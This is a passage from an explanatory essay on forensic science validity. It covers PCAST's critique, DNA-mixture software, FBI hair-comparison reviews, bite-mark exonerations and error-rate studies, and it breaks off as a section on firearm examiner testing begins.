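PCAST asked the Justice Department and others to name the studies. In late December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer. In its addendum, approved in January 2017, PCAST reported that 26 parties had replied and had cited more than 400 papers, the vast majority of which it had already reviewed. It also searched Interpol's summaries of the forensic literature. Neither the replies nor the search changed any of its conclusions.

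Some replies confirmed the gaps. Lesley Hammer, a leading footwear researcher, told PCAST that nobody had yet published a test of whether examiners can trace a print to the right shoe by its random marks, though a first study was under way at West Virginia University. Stephen Bunch, a pioneer of firearm testing, argued that PCAST had been too quick to dismiss some older studies with imperfect designs. He reanalysed one of his own, which had tested eight FBI examiners, and obtained an upper bound on the error rate of 4.3 percent, about twice the bound from the study PCAST had accepted.

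The U.S. Department of Justice returned to the subject on January 13, 2021, a week before the end of the first Trump administration, with a statement disputing PCAST's premise that feature comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. Several courts had by then relied on PCAST to limit what firearm examiners could say, according to the department's *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors* and the fuller text in HSToday.

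The idea behind this is reasonable. A firearm examiner looks at two patterns and puts them into a category rather than reading a number off an instrument. It is not obvious that rules for testing instruments such as thermometers should govern that kind of judgment. If they should not, perhaps a field can validate its methods in some other way.

But the case for testing does not depend on whether feature comparison is called "metrology". A pregnancy test also puts people into categories, and we can still count how often it is wrong. An examiner who says that two cartridge cases came from the same gun is also either right or wrong, so we can count those errors too.

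The 2021 statement drew sharp replies from campaigners. The Innocence Project's *January 13, 2021 DOJ Statement on PCAST report* (2021), a letter from a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, accused the department of misstating basic scientific principles. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), submitted for the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract the statement. Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021) complained that the statement was unsigned and unattributed. The lack of a named author is a fair reason to give the statement less authority, though its arguments could still be correct.

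The department's own research agency, the National Institute of Justice, seems to have taken a different view of black-box studies. *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) credits the FBI's test with continuing to influence how the justice system understands the validity and reliability of forensic testimony.

Prosecutors also worry that guilty people may go free if judges exclude the evidence, a concern some forensic practitioners raised about bite marks. PCAST replied that the remedy for an unreliable method is to develop a reliable one. Its standard also applied only to evidence in court, so detectives could keep using unproven methods to look for leads. One could add that a match is only one piece of evidence among many and that defence lawyers can challenge it before the jury, but they cannot use cross-examination to reveal an error rate that nobody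 has measured.

### The examiners' objections

Most of the examiners' organizations that replied agreed that black-box studies are valuable, but many denied that they are essential. These organizations considered testing the best evidence, but held that decades of research on how features vary, together with training, experience and professional standards, can also establish that a method works.

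PCAST rejected a "hierarchy" of evidence and insisted that only testing can establish validity. Such a hierarchy is a sensible way to think about many scientific questions. Knowing that guns leave varied marks, and that examiners train for years to compare them, does make it more likely that examiners do better than chance. But PCAST noted that none of the organizations that replied had described a way to establish validity without testing.

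PCAST could have conceded that the other evidence has some value without weakening its case, since none of it supplies an error rate. In the hair examiners' reply, an OSAC committee admitted that hair comparison had no known error rate, which was the central issue for PCAST, but denied that this lack made the discipline "any less scientific".

OSAC's fingerprint committee was among those that compared forensic science with medicine. Doctors often treat patients based on experience and judgment, without a clinical trial to support every decision, and nobody thinks they should stop. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and may follow a hunch, but that an expert witness may not, because the law requires reliable methods.

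That reply explains why courts should be stricter than hospitals, but medicine also does more testing than the comparison implies. Medical laboratories routinely publish their error rates. PCAST used blood typing to answer a related objection, that an average error rate may not fit the case at hand. It may not fit a particular patient either, but before giving a transfusion, doctors still want to know how often the laboratory gets blood types wrong.

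The fingerprint committee also objected that if black-box studies are the only route to validity, laboratories may spend all their limited research funds on them. They would then know how often examiners are wrong but have no money left to develop objective methods that would make fewer mistakes. The forensic scientist Christophe Champod had raised a similar concern about research on bias in 2014. His critics replied that so little money was going into any of this work that one kind of research was not yet displacing another.

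PCAST accepted much of this argument. Where black-box studies had already established a method, as with fingerprints, it agreed that money would be better spent on developing objective methods. It said that untested fields should either test their subjective methods before testifying about them or stop testifying while they developed objective replacements.

### Does DNA-mixture software need testing?

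An objective method needs testing too, though one software developer disagreed. He worked on analyzing mixed DNA from several people, such as the traces on a steering wheel.

A laboratory reads DNA at a set of fixed locations, where each person has up to two variants, called alleles. In a mixture, the contributors' alleles overlap, some fail to show up, and the copying process creates small false signals called stutter. Analysts often cannot tell how many people contributed.

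At first, examiners interpreted complex DNA mixtures by judgment and simple formulas, with alarming results. In a study that PCAST describes, de Keijser and colleagues gave 19 DNA experts the same profiles from an invented robbery. One expert excluded the suspect, and another declared a match that would occur by chance about once in 209 million. In a real Virginia case that ended in a death sentence, the prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 billion. A later paper argued reasonably that it was closer to 1 in 2. When Texas laboratories recalculated old results in 2015, one figure changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

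Newer programs replace the examiner's judgment with a likelihood ratio. They divide the probability of the observed signals if the suspect contributed to the mixture by the probability of those signals if the suspect did not. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed.

Two of these programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results in a murder case in Potsdam, New York, on whether the defendant had contributed about 1 percent of the DNA in a sample from the victim's fingernail. In August 2016 the judge excluded the evidence because nobody had tested the software enough, and the defendant was later acquitted.

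PCAST then brought together the two developers, John Buckleton of STRmix and Mark Perlin of TrueAllele, with John Butler of NIST. Buckleton agreed that developers had to test their software on different kinds of mixtures. Perlin said this was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for the likelihood ratio in his program to implicate someone wrongly.

Probability theory gives him some support. If a program's model of the DNA is correct, the chance that a non-contributor will get a likelihood ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. For example, no more than one non-contributor in a million would be expected to get a ratio of a million or more. A false result is still possible, and the limit is not guaranteed if the model is wrong.

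PCAST objected on this last point. Likelihood ratios are sound mathematics, but a program that calculates one needs assumptions about real DNA, including how much stutter to expect at each location and how often an allele will fail to appear. Those assumptions have to be checked against data. The mathematics also does not prevent programming mistakes, and the New York court could not use it to decide which of the two programs to believe.

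The existing tests had covered only part of the range. PCAST found that the software's own developers had carried out most of them, and that no independent group had compared the programs. PCAST noted in its addendum that the few studies of four- and five-person mixtures often used DNA from only a handful of people. The difficulty of a mixture, however, depends heavily on how far its contributors' alleles overlap. The 1 percent contribution in the Potsdam case was far below the 20 percent for which PCAST thought the evidence adequate. PCAST advised judges to ask whether the published tests had covered samples like the one before them, with as many contributors, as little DNA and as small a share from the suspect.

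## What DNA and case reviews revealed about hair and bite-mark testimony

DNA analysis let courts check some old comparisons against a more reliable answer, which casework almost never provides. If a laboratory had kept a hair that an examiner compared under the microscope in 1982, a biologist could test its DNA decades later. The two methods use different information, so the DNA test is unlikely to repeat the examiner's mistake. By 1996, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*, the Justice Department had reported that DNA testing had cleared 28 people, many of them convicted with the help of hair comparison.

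This check works only if someone kept the evidence and its DNA bears on who committed the crime. A shed hair often contains too little ordinary DNA to test, so laboratories test mitochondrial DNA instead, which cells hold in many copies. A presentation for the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission cites a review of 691 casework hairs in which more than 92 percent gave at least a partial result.

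People inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, so relatives on the mother's side share it. Some strangers share it too. If a hair's mitochondrial DNA differs from the defendant's, the hair is almost certainly not his, but if it matches, he is only one of the people the hair could have come from.

### The FBI's recheck of its own hair comparisons

Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, looked at 170 hairs sent to the FBI Laboratory between 1996 and 2000 and set the microscope results beside the DNA results. The North Carolina presentation reproduces their full table, condensed here:

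| Result under the microscope | DNA agrees | DNA differs | No clear DNA result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association (could share a source) | 69 | 9 | 2 | 80 |
| Inconclusive | 15 | 20 | 2 | 37 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Not compared | 13 | 18 | 3 | 34 |

Examiners had associated 80 hairs with a known person, but DNA testing showed that nine of them came from someone else. PCAST cited this 11 percent rate and called the study a landmark, the first systematic attempt to measure false associations in a large set of real cases.

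The 11 percent is not the false positive rate, which leaves out the hairs that really came from the known person:

- Share of associations that were wrong: 9 / 80 = 11 percent
- False positive rate among definite conclusions: 9 / (9 + 17) = 35 percent
- False positive rate with inconclusive answers included: 9 / (9 + 17 + 20) = 20 percent

All three figures are based on the same nine mistakes. The first is much lower because most of the hairs that examiners associated with someone probably came from that person. If police had sent in ten times as many hairs from the wrong people and the examiners had performed as before, they would have made 90 false associations alongside the same 69 apparently correct ones. Then 57 percent of their associations would have been wrong, but the false positive rate would still have been 35 percent.

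PCAST missed this second figure. The paper's table lists 17 different-source hairs that examiners had correctly excluded. The Justice Department had argued that the paper did not count these hairs, so nobody could calculate a false positive rate from it, and PCAST agreed.

The 35 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 26 hairs, and PCAST's own method would put the upper bound at a little over 50 percent. The hairs were also not a random sample of casework. A laboratory has little reason to run a DNA test on a hair that an examiner has already excluded, so correct exclusions are probably underrepresented, which would make the rate look too high. The 11 percent figure may be too low, since some of the 69 hairs whose DNA agreed could have come from a relative or a stranger with the same DNA type.

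Houck and Budowle wrote that "only" nine associations had failed and concluded that the microscope was useful, especially together with DNA. They had some grounds for this, since DNA did not contradict any microscopic exclusion. But an association was weak evidence against a defendant. With no false exclusions, the Bayes factor is 1 / 0.35, or about 3, compared with about 63 in the earlier cartridge-case example.

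Defenders of hair comparison deny that the nine associations contradicted by DNA were mistakes. A presentation on the National Academies website compares them to blood typing. If a bloodstain and a suspect are both type A, the typing is correct even if DNA later shows that the blood came from someone else. The Justice Department likewise called a false association a "limitation of the science." It reported that DNA had supported about 88 percent of the associations but did not say what happened with the rest.

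The analogy is fair to the examiner, who may have described both hairs accurately, though it helps the jury much less. Laboratories can estimate how many people have type A blood, and a juror who knows that figure will not overvalue the match, but nobody had a comparable figure for hair.

### The FBI's review of what its examiners told juries

At Donald Gates's 1982 trial, FBI examiner Michael Malone testified that hairs on the victim's body were "microscopically indistinguishable" from Gates's. Gates was exonerated in 2009. After two more people were exonerated in cases where other FBI hair examiners had testified, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed in 2012 to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

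The fullest public account of that review is by Cole, Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, a study for the National Registry of Exonerations. The reviewers started with more than 21,000 cases involving hair comparison. They kept those in which an FBI examiner had linked a hair to someone before 2000, the link mattered to the case, the defendant was convicted and nobody had done a DNA analysis. Then they read the trial transcripts they could get and looked for three kinds of statement, each of which they considered beyond the limits of the science:

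1. The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one specific person and nobody else.
2. The examiner gave a probability that the hair came from a particular source, or said how rare such a match would be.
3. The examiner cited the number of hairs examined over the years, and how few from different people had looked alike, to support the claim that this hair was a particular person's.

The third kind is again the argument from experience. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit said they had not been properly trained to tell jurors how often different people's hairs appear to match.

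In 2015 the FBI announced that 257 of 268 transcripts, or 96 percent, contained at least one erroneous statement about hair comparison. By 2018 the count was 450 of 484, or 93 percent. Reviewers counted a transcript as erroneous for a single such statement, even if the examiner had elsewhere admitted that hair comparison cannot identify a person. This strict rule explains little of the result, because the 450 transcripts contained more than 2,000 erroneous statements, an average of four or five each.

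When there was no transcript, the reviewers read the laboratory's written report. About half of these reports, 856 of 1,729, contained an erroneous statement. Most were short and followed templates, which left less room for exaggeration. They may also have come largely from cases that ended in guilty pleas. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible reason testimony had a higher error rate than the reports is that examiners wanted to help win the trial.

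An examiner's report and testimony could be compared in one case, that of Emerson Stevens. The FBI examiner wrote in his report that a hair "could have originated from" the victim, wording the review would have accepted. At trial, he added that the hair had "a unique pattern".

Outsiders cannot check the review because the FBI has never published the transcripts, the case names or a breakdown of the three kinds of error. Cole and colleagues had to reconstruct the coding rules from documents released under freedom of information law. PCAST's criteria for testing a method require open data, and a review this important should have met the same requirement.

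The defendants' outcomes are also hard to trace. As of 2023, the vast majority of the 257 defendants from the first announcement had not been exonerated. Cole and colleagues knew of 19 exonerated people whom FBI hair examiners had given evidence against, and could confirm that six of their cases were in the review. The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local examiners, and it urged the states to conduct their own reviews. At most 17 states appear to have done so. Only Texas shared its data with Cole and colleagues. Reviewers there found erroneous statements in 25 of 58 transcripts.

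### Overstated testimony and wrong comparisons

The 96 percent is a rate of erroneous testimony, though some news reports treated it as the share of hair comparisons that were wrong. An examiner who tells a jury that a hair can only be the defendant's has overstated the evidence, even if the hair is his. The reviewers had deliberately chosen cases without DNA analysis, so they could not independently check whose hair it was. As Cole and colleagues point out, the 96 percent figure is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent.

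Appropriately worded testimony can also rest on hairs that were unsuitable for comparison. In the Central Park jogger case, a hair examiner testified that hairs found on one of the accused teenagers, Kevin Richardson, "could have" come from the victim. The FBI's reviewers would have called this wording appropriate. In her closing speech, the prosecutor went further and said that hair found on Richardson "matched" the victim's. After DNA evidence had cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said that the hairs had not been suitable for comparison.

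Cautious hair testimony was common in cases that ended in wrongful convictions. Cole and colleagues counted at least 129 people whose false convictions rested at least partly on hair comparison, and analysed 125 of these cases in detail. Those 125 people spent an average of more than 15 years in prison, and 15 had been sentenced to death. In 99 of the cases, a state or local examiner, or at least one not known to work for the FBI, had said that a hair could have come from the person in question. Sixty-one percent of these examiners had testified appropriately by the FBI's rules.

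Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony, because jurors who hear "consistent with" may take it to mean a match. This is plausible, but their count cannot establish it. If most state examiners testified cautiously in all their cases, most of those in the wrongful convictions would have done so too, even if exaggeration was far more likely to cause a wrongful conviction in any given trial. Cole and colleagues also lacked complete transcripts in about 70 percent of cases, so they probably missed some exaggerations. The figures do show that better wording would not have prevented all of these convictions.

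Exonerations are a biased sample for estimating the error rate of hair comparison, because they include only people who were convicted. Among the exonerees whose cases involved hair comparison, examiners had reported a possible common source in 117 and an exclusion in 49, so about 70 percent of the clear answers pointed toward an innocent person. But when an examiner excludes an innocent suspect, the police may drop the case or the jury may acquit, and the correct answer never enters the registry. A false association is more likely to be counted because it makes conviction more likely. The 70 percent could therefore be far above the real false positive rate.

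It is also impossible to divide the 129 by the number of hair comparisons ever made, because nobody knows that number or how many of the comparisons involved hairs from different people. Most old cases have no surviving evidence that could expose a mistake. The exonerations prove that false associations helped to convict innocent people many times, and they set a minimum for how often it happened.

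### Three sets of bite-mark convictions

Bite-mark cases are harder to check because a bruise has no DNA profile of its own, though other evidence from the same crime sometimes does.

Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer were each convicted of raping and murdering a little girl, in separate crimes in Noxubee County, Mississippi. The journalist Radley Balko (2026) attributes both convictions to testimony from the dentist Michael West and the pathologist Steven Hayne. DNA from the Brewer case eventually led investigators to another man, who confessed to both murders, and Brooks and Brewer were exonerated in 2008. The DNA showed that Brewer, whose teeth West had matched to the marks, was not the attacker, but it left open whether the marks were bites at all. West once mistook crawfish bites on a body for human ones, according to Reason's *Will This Mississippi Man on Death Row Get a Chance*.

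West had estimated his own error rate as "something less than that of my lord and savior Jesus Christ."

West and Hayne also gave evidence against Jimmie Duncan. In 1998 a Louisiana jury convicted Duncan of murdering his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux, and he was sent to death row. In 2008 his lawyers found a video, which the jury never saw, of West examining the child's body. It shows him pushing and dragging a cast of Duncan's teeth into her skin more than 50 times. A former head of the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the dentists' certifying body, called what West did "a fraud, simply put".

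A state judge declared Duncan innocent in April 2025, and he left prison that November while the state appealed. On June 29, 2026, the Louisiana Supreme Court declared him "factually innocent". According to Reason, the court found that his conviction had depended substantially on experts whose reliability "appears questionable at best". The courts cleared him without a DNA match to another culprit. Duncan's lawyers now suspect that the girl had a seizure and drowned in the bath.

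If West manufactured the marks, the case is better evidence of weak safeguards than of how often an honest dentist is wrong. The video existed before the trial, yet undoing the conviction still took almost three decades.

Balko counts Duncan as the ninth person exonerated after a conviction that involved testimony from Hayne, West or both. West testified in dozens of cases and Hayne in thousands, but these counts can't give a meaningful error rate. Most of Hayne's cases had nothing to do with bite marks, and lawyers and journalists have spent 20 years investigating few of the other cases.

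No independent evidence has settled whether the bite-mark testimony against Charles McCrory was right. Someone beat and stabbed his wife, Julie, to death at her home in Andalusia, Alabama, in May 1985. Her arm had two small marks, together no wider than a penny. Before the trial, the dentist Richard Souviron, who had testified against the serial killer Ted Bundy, wrote that McCrory's teeth "could have" made them. He added that, barring unusual circumstances, nobody could positively identify a person from two teeth. He still testified at the trial that McCrory's teeth had made the marks, but has since retracted that testimony.

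In 2021, just before a hearing on the new evidence, prosecutors offered to release McCrory from prison if he said he was guilty, The Intercept reported in *A Bogus Bite Mark Sent Him to Prison for Murder* (2022). He refused, according to *What to Know About Charles McCrory* by the Innocence Project, which helps represent him.

Alabama's appeals court let the conviction stand. It reasoned that even without the expert, jurors could compare the photographs with a mould of McCrory's teeth themselves. This resembles the argument that let bite marks into court in *People v. Marx* and has the same weakness.

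On September 21, 2026, federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. granted McCrory habeas corpus relief, the remedy for prisoners whose convictions violate the Constitution. In his opinion, quoted in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), Huffaker wrote that the state court's reasoning "blinks reality" and that bite-mark identification "amounts to nothing more than rank speculation". The state also had evidence of an affair and witnesses who said they saw McCrory's car outside the house before dawn, but Huffaker called the case "thin" without the bite mark.

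Huffaker found that the bite-mark testimony had made the trial fundamentally unfair, but he did not find McCrory innocent. He gave Alabama 180 days after the order becomes final to start a new trial. A clump of hair in Julie McCrory's hand matched neither her nor her husband, and the record contains no indication that anyone has tested its DNA. The state asked Huffaker to reconsider, while McCrory's lawyers asked for his release on bond. As of October 30, HR NEWS had found no report of a ruling on either request, and McCrory was still in prison.

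## Controlled tests of bite-mark comparison

Case reviews could not show how often forensic dentists are wrong, but a few researchers have tried to measure the error rate using bite marks whose source they knew.

A dentist who links a wound to a suspect's teeth relies on three claims: that front teeth differ from person to person, that skin records the differences, and that an examiner can read them in the wound. If any of these claims is false, the method fails. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) examined each claim separately in *Bitemark Analysis*, a review for NIST.

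### One in six trillion

The best-known support for the claim that everyone's teeth are different is a 1984 paper by Rawson and colleagues, who called human dentition "unique beyond any reasonable doubt". They used 397 bites in wax supplied by American dentists and, as PCAST describes, took 12 measurements from each. They multiplied the possibilities together to get about 6.08 trillion combinations of tooth positions in the lower jaw alone. They concluded that two bites had less than a one in six trillion chance of agreeing, and that five matching teeth were enough to rule out everyone else.

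Multiplication easily produces numbers this large. Twelve measurements that can each take only 12 values have almost nine trillion combinations. But the number of combinations gives the odds against a coincidence only if every value is equally common and the measurements are independent, meaning that knowing the position of one tooth doesn't help predict the position of the next. Rawson and colleagues assumed, without evidence, that the measurements were uncorrelated.

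An invented example shows how much uneven values matter. Suppose each of 12 independent measurements has ten possible values. If all ten are equally common, two strangers agree on one measurement with probability 0.1, and on all 12 with probability 0.1^12, or one in a trillion. Now suppose that half of all people share one value and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine:

- Agreement on one measurement: 0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)² = 0.278
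- Agreement on all 12: 0.278^12, or about 1 in 5 million

A coincidence is now about 200,000 times more likely, and correlated teeth would usually make it more likely still.

Rawson and colleagues never compared their 397 bites with one another. Bush, Bush and Sheets later compared laser scans of 344 dental casts in this way and found 32 five-tooth matches. Under the 1984 model, the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million. They also found that tooth positions were correlated and unevenly distributed.

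The 344 casts form 58,996 pairs, so if each match was one pair, about one pair in 1,800 agreed on five teeth. At that rate, a person in a city of a million would match, on average, more than 500 others on five teeth. A stricter definition of a match would have produced fewer matches.

Other research on the uniqueness of teeth is no more reassuring. Sauerwein and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Franco and colleagues, who searched more than 1,200 articles and found four that claimed uniqueness and nine that reported matches between different people's teeth. Reidar Sognnaes, a dentist in the *Marx* case, wrote a frequently cited paper in favour of uniqueness, but he compared only five pairs of identical twins and gave no measure of error. By 1960, the British researcher Ron Fearnhead had correctly matched models of teeth to bites in cheese, apples and chocolate, but then found that an unrelated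 model fitted the marks "just as perfectly". He concluded that courts should never admit identifications from tooth marks bruised into flesh.

A feature shared by one person in 1,800 would be strong evidence if a wound preserved the positions of five teeth as accurately as a laser scan does.

### What skin does to a bite

Skin is under tension, which is greater in one direction than in the other. The direction and amount of tension depend on the part of the body and posture, so a bite mark made on a raised arm can change shape when the arm is lowered. *Exploring the degrees of distortion in simulated human bite marks*, a 2019 study, distinguishes this postural distortion from distortion from the skin itself.

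In 2009, Mary Bush and colleagues used a single set of teeth to make repeated bite marks on human cadavers, and no two marks looked the same. Experiments on living pigs also produced significant distortion in all directions. Bush, Cooper and Dorion concluded in 2010 that distortion was too large and too variable for existing procedures to reliably include or exclude a suspect.

Examiners have tried to correct for distortion by enlarging or shrinking the photograph. Resizing can't fully correct it, because parts of a single bite mark stretch by different amounts. An examiner who can choose the correction can also use it to explain away a real difference between the wound and the suspect's teeth.

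Lewis and Marroquin (2015) pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 living volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions, and measured the marks in photographs. The widths of individual teeth were off by as much as 53.8 percent, and the width of the arch by as much as 41.9 percent. They tested only the shoulder, but errors of that size would obscure the small differences between people's teeth.

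Two cadaver studies suggest how distortion in a bite mark could affect an innocent suspect. In one, more than 16 percent of the teeth that had not made the bite could not be excluded as its source. In the other, 38 percent of the marks were distorted enough that an innocent person might not be excluded.

Cadavers and pigs are imperfect substitutes for a living victim. Pigs have a thicker layer of fat, and a cadaver does not struggle, swell, bruise or heal. Sauerwein and colleagues expect comparisons to be less accurate in real cases than in these experiments, though nobody has measured the difference. Their expectation is plausible because a wound changes as it heals. A 1974 paper by Millington, in a bibliography on NIST's website, describes dramatic changes in the quality of bite marks over time.

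### Tests of who made the bite

Few researchers have tested whether examiners can identify the biter. In a 1975 test that PCAST reviews, 24 volunteers bit the skin of freshly slaughtered pigs, and Whittaker asked two examiners to match photographs of the bites with models of the volunteers' teeth. The examiners attributed 28 percent of the photographs to the wrong person when they were taken immediately after the bite, 65 percent after an hour, and 84 percent after 24 hours.

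An examiner who named a biter from day-old marks was wrong five times out of six. Guessing among 24 candidates would be wrong about 96 percent of the time, so the marks still held some information. In *Marx*, investigators waited more than six weeks to take an impression of the wound.

Two tests published in 2001 used dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO). In one, Arheart and Pretty asked 32 of these dentists to compare four bite marks with seven sets of teeth. The dentists rated 11 percent of the wrong pairings as at least a possible match. One mark was a bite in a block of cheese, and the other three came from criminal cases, in which the person convicted was treated as the correct biter. That is a weak basis for scoring the dentists' answers, because some convictions involving bite-mark evidence have been overturned.

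In the other 2001 test, ten certified dentists each worked on ten problems, with one bite mark and two possible sources per problem. The researchers made the marks by clamping dental models onto slaughtered pigs, and kept only those they thought showed enough detail. The mean false positive rate was 15.9 percent.

Both tests probably overstated the dentists' skill. The right teeth were always among the choices in Arheart and Pretty's test, and in eight of the ten problems in the other test, so a dentist could do well just by picking the closest fit. In real cases, the police may not have found the biter.

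A 2010 test came closer to that situation. Researchers used a biting machine to mark live pigs with the teeth of three people, A, B and D. They then gave 29 examiners photographs of 18 bites and the teeth of A, B and a fourth person, C, and allowed them to answer "none of the above". When D had made the bite, the nine certified dentists in the group matched it to A, B or C 17 percent of the time. The PCAST report does not specify whether the denominator of this figure, or of the 15.9 percent figure, includes inconclusive answers.

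If dentists wrongly match 17 percent of innocent suspects and, on a generous assumption, recognize every true biter, a declared match has a Bayes factor of 1 / 0.17, or about 6. It would raise the probability that a suspect was the biter from 1 percent to about 6 percent.

None of these tests comes close to meeting PCAST's criteria for a black-box study. They were small, and bite marks may be harder or easier to read on pig skin than on human skin, so the 17 percent figure is a poor estimate of the error rate in casework. But if forensic dentists want courts to trust their identifications, they need at least one good result from a sound test, and they have none.

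### Is it a bite at all?

Shoe soles and belt buckles can leave marks that an examiner might confuse with bites. Forensic dentists know about this problem. *Non-Bitemarks That I Have Known* (Wood, Nerkowski and Gardner, 2020) presents several cases in which someone had mistaken other injuries for bites.

Pretty and Freeman (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, measured how well certified examiners agree. They showed photographs of 100 patterned injuries to ABFO-certified examiners, of whom 38 completed the study by PCAST's count and 39 by NIST's. For each injury the examiners answered three questions:

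1. Is there enough evidence to give an opinion on whether this is a human bite mark?
2. Is it a human bite mark, suggestive of one, or not one?
3. Does it show distinct arches and individual tooth marks?

All the examiners gave the same answer to the first question in only four of the 100 cases, and at least 90 percent agreed in only 20. At least 90 percent agreed on all three questions in only eight cases.

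The study had no ground truth, so it cannot show how often the examiners were right. But when one large group called an injury a bite and another large group said it was not, many examiners must have been wrong. Disagreement over whether the evidence is sufficient is less damning, because a cautious examiner may see the same marks as a bold one but require more evidence to reach a conclusion.

Forensic dentists object that the study was never published or peer-reviewed, and that poor photographs or uneven training might explain the results. The objection about publication is fair, though Karen Kafadar, one of PCAST's advisers, reviewed the raw data. If uneven training is the cause, better training could eventually improve the results, but the dentists in the study were already certified, and juries hear from dentists with the training they have now.

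Two other studies also found disagreement among forensic dentists. In Australia, Page, Taylor and Blenkin showed 15 of them six injuries, five of which living victims had confirmed were bites. The dentists disagreed about all six, and those with more than 20 years' experience tended to have the widest range of opinions. One was certain that an image showed a bite because "I know from experience that that's teeth". Another doubted it, having "never seen anything like that". In a 2016 British study, Reesu and Brown found that forensic dentists disagreed about whether a mark was a bite and whether an adult or a child had made it. When asked again eight weeks later, some changed their answers.

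### The dentists' replies and the new guidelines

The American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) no longer supports the certainty that dentists once expressed in court. Under its 2018 guidelines, the strongest conclusion an examiner can give against a suspect is that his teeth are not excluded as the source of the bite mark. The ABFO does not approve the word "match" or any unconditional link to one person.

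This is a real improvement, but as with hair, nobody can tell the jury how many other people would not be excluded either.

Sauerwein and colleagues went further than the guidelines and concluded that the data do not support using bite marks even to exclude people. They considered more than 400 sources and the views of almost 50 participants in a 2019 workshop. NIST finalized the review in March 2023 with only minor changes. The standards body OSAC then barred its forensic dentistry subcommittee from writing standards on recognizing or comparing bite marks, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), a post on the For-Sci-Law blog.

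Three organizations of forensic dentists replied jointly in AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They conceded that the field had long ago stopped attributing a bite to an individual, that the accuracy of marks in skin "remains uncertain", and that disagreement among examiners was a major issue. They complained, correctly, that none of the review's four authors was a forensic dentist, although two forensic dentists helped to organize the workshop and others attended it.

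The dentists' best argument is that teeth, like height or eye colour, can help narrow a search without being unique. But they agree that the frequencies of dental features need more research, and an examiner would still have to identify those features accurately from marks in skin.

The dentists also suggest that a distorted mark might still show whether an adult or a child made the bite. Whittaker, Brickley and Evans had already tested this with 29 forensic dental experts and 80 other people, using colour prints from 50 court cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every group scored between 0.62 and 0.69. The study scored answers against the court verdicts, so some answers marked wrong may have been right, but the result gives little support to the dentists' suggestion.

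The reply also argues that the known misidentifications date from the 1980s and 1990s, under standards that dentists no longer follow. But wrongful convictions often take decades to come to light, so most of the recent mistakes are probably still unknown. The 2010 accuracy test and the 2015 agreement study also came well after that period.

The dentists' case for using bite marks to exclude suspects is stronger morally than scientifically. They point out that excluding a suspect can prevent a wrongful conviction, and ask why critics who oppose bite-mark evidence for the prosecution hire forensic dentists for the defence. A defence expert can explain why an earlier match was unfounded without knowing who made the mark. But an expert who says the defendant's teeth could not have made it assumes that the skin recorded the biter's teeth accurately, and the distortion experiments count against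 an exclusion as much as against a match.

Richard Souviron, who retracted his testimony against Charles McCrory, proposed another fallback with Leslie Haller in 2017. They accepted that comparing a mark with a suspect's teeth lacked a sound scientific basis, but defended "analysis" of the mark itself to determine whether it is a human bite, whether the biter was affectionate or violent, and whether the victim was alive. The For-Sci-Law post questions whether experiments show that dentists can do most of these things. The agreement studies suggest that dentists struggle even to determine whether a mark is a human bite.

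### Whether to keep trying

Newer work has not changed these findings much. Christoloukas, Mitsea and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Bitemark Analysis’s Potential Application in Forensic Identification*, still treated "the uniqueness of human dentition" as a premise. *Distinguishing actual from 3D-printed bite marks in forensic odontology*, published in January 2026, reports substantial differences between real and artificial marks even under standardized laboratory conditions, and its model leaves out the mobility and unevenness of skin. A research-needs form on NIST's website, which cites the 2023 review, calls for studies of the method's validity and lists no known unpublished work that might meet that need.

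Experts disagree about whether to pay for such studies. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* accepts NIST's findings but argues that there is no alternative to investing in systematic, computer-assisted research. The forensic dentists also want significant funding. PCAST advised against spending much because it thought the method was unlikely ever to become valid.

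PCAST's advice seems right, mainly because skin preserves bite marks poorly. Researchers could build a database of teeth and train examiners to agree with one another, but neither would recover detail missing from the wound. Better scanners would only produce a more exact picture of a distorted mark. Realistic test cases are also hard to create, because ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers bite volunteers as hard as an attacker would.

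Dentists could still do an inexpensive study comparing bite-mark opinions with DNA or saliva results from the same cases. In their reply to NIST, they called it an important unanswered question how many opinions such tests had later confirmed. Laboratories that kept both the swabs and the dentists' original opinions could count the failures as well as the confirmations. A good result would be interesting, but it would not create much need for the method, because the ABFO's guidelines already tell examiners to swab the wound for biological evidence, and saliva can identify a biter far more reliably than the shape of a bruise can.

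## Black-box studies of firearm comparison

Researchers have tested firearm examiners far more often than forensic dentists, and in many of those tests the examiners made no false matches. In 2009 the chief of the FBI's firearms unit cited such results to support the claim that a qualified examiner "will rarely if ever commit a false-positive error". PCAST reviewed the most widely cited tests and concluded that many of them seriously underestimated the false positive rate because of how researchers had designed them.

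### Tests that always include the right gun

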